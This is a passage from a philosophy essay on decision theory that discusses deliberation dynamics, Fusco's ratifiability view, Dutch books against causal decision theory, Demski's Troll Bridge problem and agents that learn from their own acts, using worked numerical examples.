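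Suppose someone pays Mary a bonus worth 1 for shooting, whether or not she hits. Shooting is now worth 8.5 − 12.5a, so on the first method the resting point moves from 0.6 to 0.68. She leans further towards shooting but, strangely, still ends up indifferent. Only a bonus of 5 or more would take her all the way to shooting.

For other choices, the agent's final credence about what she will do depends on her initial one. In an example of Fusco's, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday a very reliable predictor left $10 for you in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. If your initial credence that you will go is 0.25, staying is worth 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. By Skyrms's rules you become increasingly confident that you will stay, and you end up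 with $10. If your initial credence had been above 0.4, you would have ended up in Secaucus with $15.

Fusco thinks an agent's choice needn't depend so heavily on her initial credences. Both acts are ratifiable, so Fusco would let the agent choose either, even if one looks worse at the start. The same applies to the student. Studying is worth 6 + 3a to her, where a is her credence that she will study, and not studying is always worth 8. On Skyrms's rules she will study only if a starts above 2/3, but on Fusco's view she may study even if a starts at 0.5.

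A causal decision theorist can't recommend studying on the grounds that the student ends up with a value of 9 instead of 8. The 9 is higher because it is calculated with a higher credence that she is diligent, and studying doesn't make her diligent. Someone who prefers studying for that reason is using the evidential rule. Fusco avoids this by permitting the act without requiring it, but then the theory gives the student no advice on whether to study, which is what she wanted to know.

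Someone who agrees with Levi and Spohn that a deliberating agent has no credences about her own acts cannot use any of this. They could avoid the question of where to stop, but Mary would then also have no credence about whether she has the lesion, because she thinks it is correlated with her choice.

### Fusco's answer to Elga

Fusco uses changing act credences to answer a proof by Elga. The proof shows that no suppositional theory can tell you both to raise your hand when you are betting on D and to keep it down when you want H to be true. Here D is the deterministic laws you believe in, and H is the proposition that the past and those laws entail that you raise your hand. In the proof, you have the same credences in both cases. Fusco replies that the prizes differ, so even if you start with the same credences, you may be confident of raising your hand by the time you act in the first case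 and confident of keeping it down in the second. If you face both choices at once, the prizes add up to a new problem, in which keeping your hand down is no longer always better. This explains how the same starting credences could lead to both acts, but the proof applies to any credences, including those you end up with in the first case. Suppose you are then nearly certain that you will raise your hand and have a credence of 0.9 in D. If your credence in D is still 0.9 on the supposition that you keep your hand down, your credence in H is at most 0.1 on that supposition and about 0.9 on the supposition that you raise it. So with those credences, raising your hand is also better in the second case if H matters enough to you. Fusco can't accept that, since she says that keeping it down is better there whatever your act credences are.

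### Selling a ticket back

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of artificial agents, claims that he can make a Dutch book against any agent whose causal and conditional expectations differ. We can set one up for Mary, with her act credence at 0.2 and payments in the same units as her other values.

1. Before she decides, a bookmaker offers her a ticket for 1. If she shoots, it pays 5 minus the value of the result, so she gets 15 if she misses and pays out 5 if she hits. If she doesn't shoot, it pays nothing. Given that she shoots, she expects 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 5 = 10. Her credence that she will shoot is 0.2, so the ticket is worth 2 to her and she buys it.
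2. When she is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 0.5. She can now shoot or refrain, and sell or keep the ticket. If she shoots, causal decision theory uses her credence of 0.25 in the lesion, which makes the ticket worth 0.25 × 15 − 0.75 × 5 = 0. If she refrains, the ticket is also worth 0. Either way, she does better to sell.
3. She has paid 1 and got back 0.5, so she has lost 0.5 whatever she does.

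Recalculating her act credence wouldn't protect her from the bookmaker. At the resting point of 0.6, shooting has a causal value of 0 and a conditional value of −5, and he can use that difference in the same way. The two values agree only when she is certain that she will shoot. If she is certain that she won't, the ticket is worthless to her from the start, so he can't sell it to her.

Mary would sell the ticket whichever act she chose, so when she bought it she could already have known that she would sell. This counts against defending her change of mind on the ground that she knows what she is doing by the time she sells. A better defence is that she should look ahead and not pay 1 for a ticket she knows she will sell for 0.5. This avoids the loss, but it means turning down a ticket she values at 2, because she doesn't trust herself to keep it.

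The argument also assumes that the bets don't affect her choice. As we saw with Spohn's argument, a bet on one's own act can create a reason to perform it. We can make the bets tiny so that they give her hardly any reason to shoot, but someone who thinks a deliberating agent has no act credence will say that the ticket never had a price for her.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a similar argument in a philosophy journal. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a single choice in which following causal decision theory leads to an expected loss, then extends it to a Dutch book over time.

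If Mary wants her two expectations to agree, she has to change one of them. She can't just use her causal credences to price the first ticket, because her price for a called-off bet on hitting would then be 0.75, while her other credences require 0.25, and de Finetti's argument would apply to her. She could use the conditional values to choose, as evidential decision theory recommends, or she could change the conditional credences themselves. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, mentions philosophers who think that deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. If Mary did this, her credence in the lesion would be the same whether she shot or not, and the bookmaker would have no difference to exploit. But she would also have to ignore what she knows about people who shoot.

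### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem that keeps Demski from concluding that agents should simply follow evidential decision theory. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An artificial agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason.

In the probabilistic version, the agent follows evidential decision theory and gives credence zero to anything it can disprove. It can't calculate credences conditional on acts it is certain not to perform, so it has a "chicken rule" for them. If its credence that it will cross is zero, it crosses. The rule is meant to stop the agent from ever proving what it will do. The troll counts crossing because of this rule as crossing for a dumb reason.

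It seems that the agent should cross as long as it is fairly confident that its own logic is consistent. Yet it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. Because of the proof, my conditional expectation for crossing was −10, which is worse than staying put. So I didn't cross because it looked better. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
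3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.

By Löb's theorem, a system of arithmetic that can prove "if X is provable, then X" can also prove X. The agent can prove line 4, so it can prove that crossing leads to −10, and it stays put. It would stay put even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain.

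Experience doesn't necessarily help. *Troll Bridge* describes a learning agent that may cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

Like Mary, the agent treats its own act as evidence that something is wrong with it. But Mary has statistics about a lesion, while the agent's only evidence that crossing would be a malfunction is a proof that depends on its accepting the same proof. Demski compares this with a chess player considering a move, who shouldn't think, "If I made that move, I would have gone mad, so the rest of my moves would be terrible." She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it would be mad. One reader replied that the agent's reasoning seems sane when put in plain English, and Demski agreed that it isn't obviously pathological.

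In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he suggests avoiding the problem by giving the agent counterfactual expectations that match its conditional ones in real situations but aren't calculated from them. Line 2 then fails, because even if there were a proof that crossing leads to −10, the agent might still have a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing, and cross for that reason. The bridge would hold, so the proof fails, and the conditional expectation can be 10 as well.

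Demski says he hasn't yet constructed such an agent. If he did, he would not be defending causal decision theory as most philosophers understand it, because an agent whose expectations matched in real situations would value shooting at −5 in Mary's position and take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Setting a coin and watching it fall

Fusco gives a different betting example, in which an agent seems to buy high and sell low but has made no mistake. Fusco starts with bets on something the agent controls. Suppose you pay $0.65 for a ticket worth $1 if p is true, and then accept $6 for promising to pay $10 if p is true. You have bought at 65 cents per dollar of prize and sold at 60. But if you can make p false, you do so and keep $5.35.

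She then returns to the two coins from one factory. Your credence that coin B lands heads is 0.82 given that coin A lands heads when flipped, but 0.5 if you place coin A heads up yourself. Paul sells you a bet for $0.65 that pays $1 if coin B lands heads and is called off unless coin A shows heads. This is a good price if you are going to flip coin A. Then William offers you $60 for a bet that pays him $100 on the same terms. You accept and place coin A heads up.

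| | Paul's bet | William's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heads, B heads | +$0.35 | −$40.00 | −$39.65 |
| A heads, B tails | −$0.65 | +$60.00 | +$59.35 |
| A tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coin B is equally likely to land either way, so you expect to gain 0.5 × 59.35 − 0.5 × 39.65 = $9.85. If you flipped coin A instead and it landed heads, you would expect to lose 0.82 × 39.65 − 0.18 × 59.35 = $21.83. So you should want William's bet if you set coin A yourself, but not if you flip it and it lands heads.

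In Fusco's model, an agent who performs one of the acts should use causal expected utility, and an agent who leaves things to nature should use evidential expected utility. This suggests an answer to Demski. When Mary buys her ticket, she is predicting what she will do, and when she sells it, she is deciding, so perhaps we should expect her to have two prices.

However, an evidential decision theorist can accept everything in the coin example. Placing coin A heads up and flipping it so that it lands heads are different acts. Your credence that B lands heads, given that you *place* A heads up, is 0.5, because placing it is no evidence about how the factory's coins are biased. The price of 0.82 is conditional on A landing heads when flipped.

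The example does show that the called-off bet has no definite price until you say how likely you are to place coin A heads up. Suppose you are equally likely to place it heads up or to flip it. Then your credence that A will show heads is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Two-thirds of this comes from placing the coin and one-third from flipping it, so your credence that B lands heads given that A shows heads is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.82, or about 0.61. When a condition can come about in several ways, some of which are your own acts, your credence given that condition depends on your act credences.

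Mary's case is harder because she can shoot in only one way, and shooting that way is evidence that she will miss. If she could also shoot in a way that people with the lesion are no more likely than others to choose, her credence in the lesion conditional on shooting that way would equal her unconditional credence, and the two theories would agree.

### Agents that learn from their own acts

Could an agent learn from experience which expectations to use? In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent that repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one. Suppose the agent believes that its choice has no effect on the contents, and one day it takes only the large box to see what happens. It gets $10 and concludes that the money was already there, so it would have got $11 by taking both.

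On another day the agent takes both boxes and gets $1, and it concludes that it would have got nothing by taking only the large one. An agent with evidential expectations would have predicted the same payments, $10 for one box and $1 for two. The two agents disagree only about the act not taken, and neither ever sees its result. Demski hopes for learning rules that would favour the evidential expectations anyway, but he presents this as an open problem.

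What an agent learns also depends on what it treats as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes learning agents that update only on their percepts (the observations they receive from their environment) and others that also update on their own actions.

Suppose two agents are in Mary's position, one that updates on its own actions and one that doesn't. Each starts with a credence of 0.3 in the lesion and shoots. Before they see the result, the first agent has a credence of 0.75 in the lesion, and the second still has 0.3. If they then hear the crowd gasp, which is twice as likely after a miss as after a hit, their credences rise to about 0.86 and 0.46. If they see that the bullet has missed, both become certain of the lesion.

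Updating only on percepts is reasonable for an agent whose actions come from outside the system it is learning about, such as an experimenter who assigns treatments by coin toss. But Mary's actions come partly from the lesion she is trying to learn about. If she updates only on percepts, then while the bullet is in the air she will be too confident that it will hit Alfred. Updating on her action as well will make her credence right, but only after she has fired.
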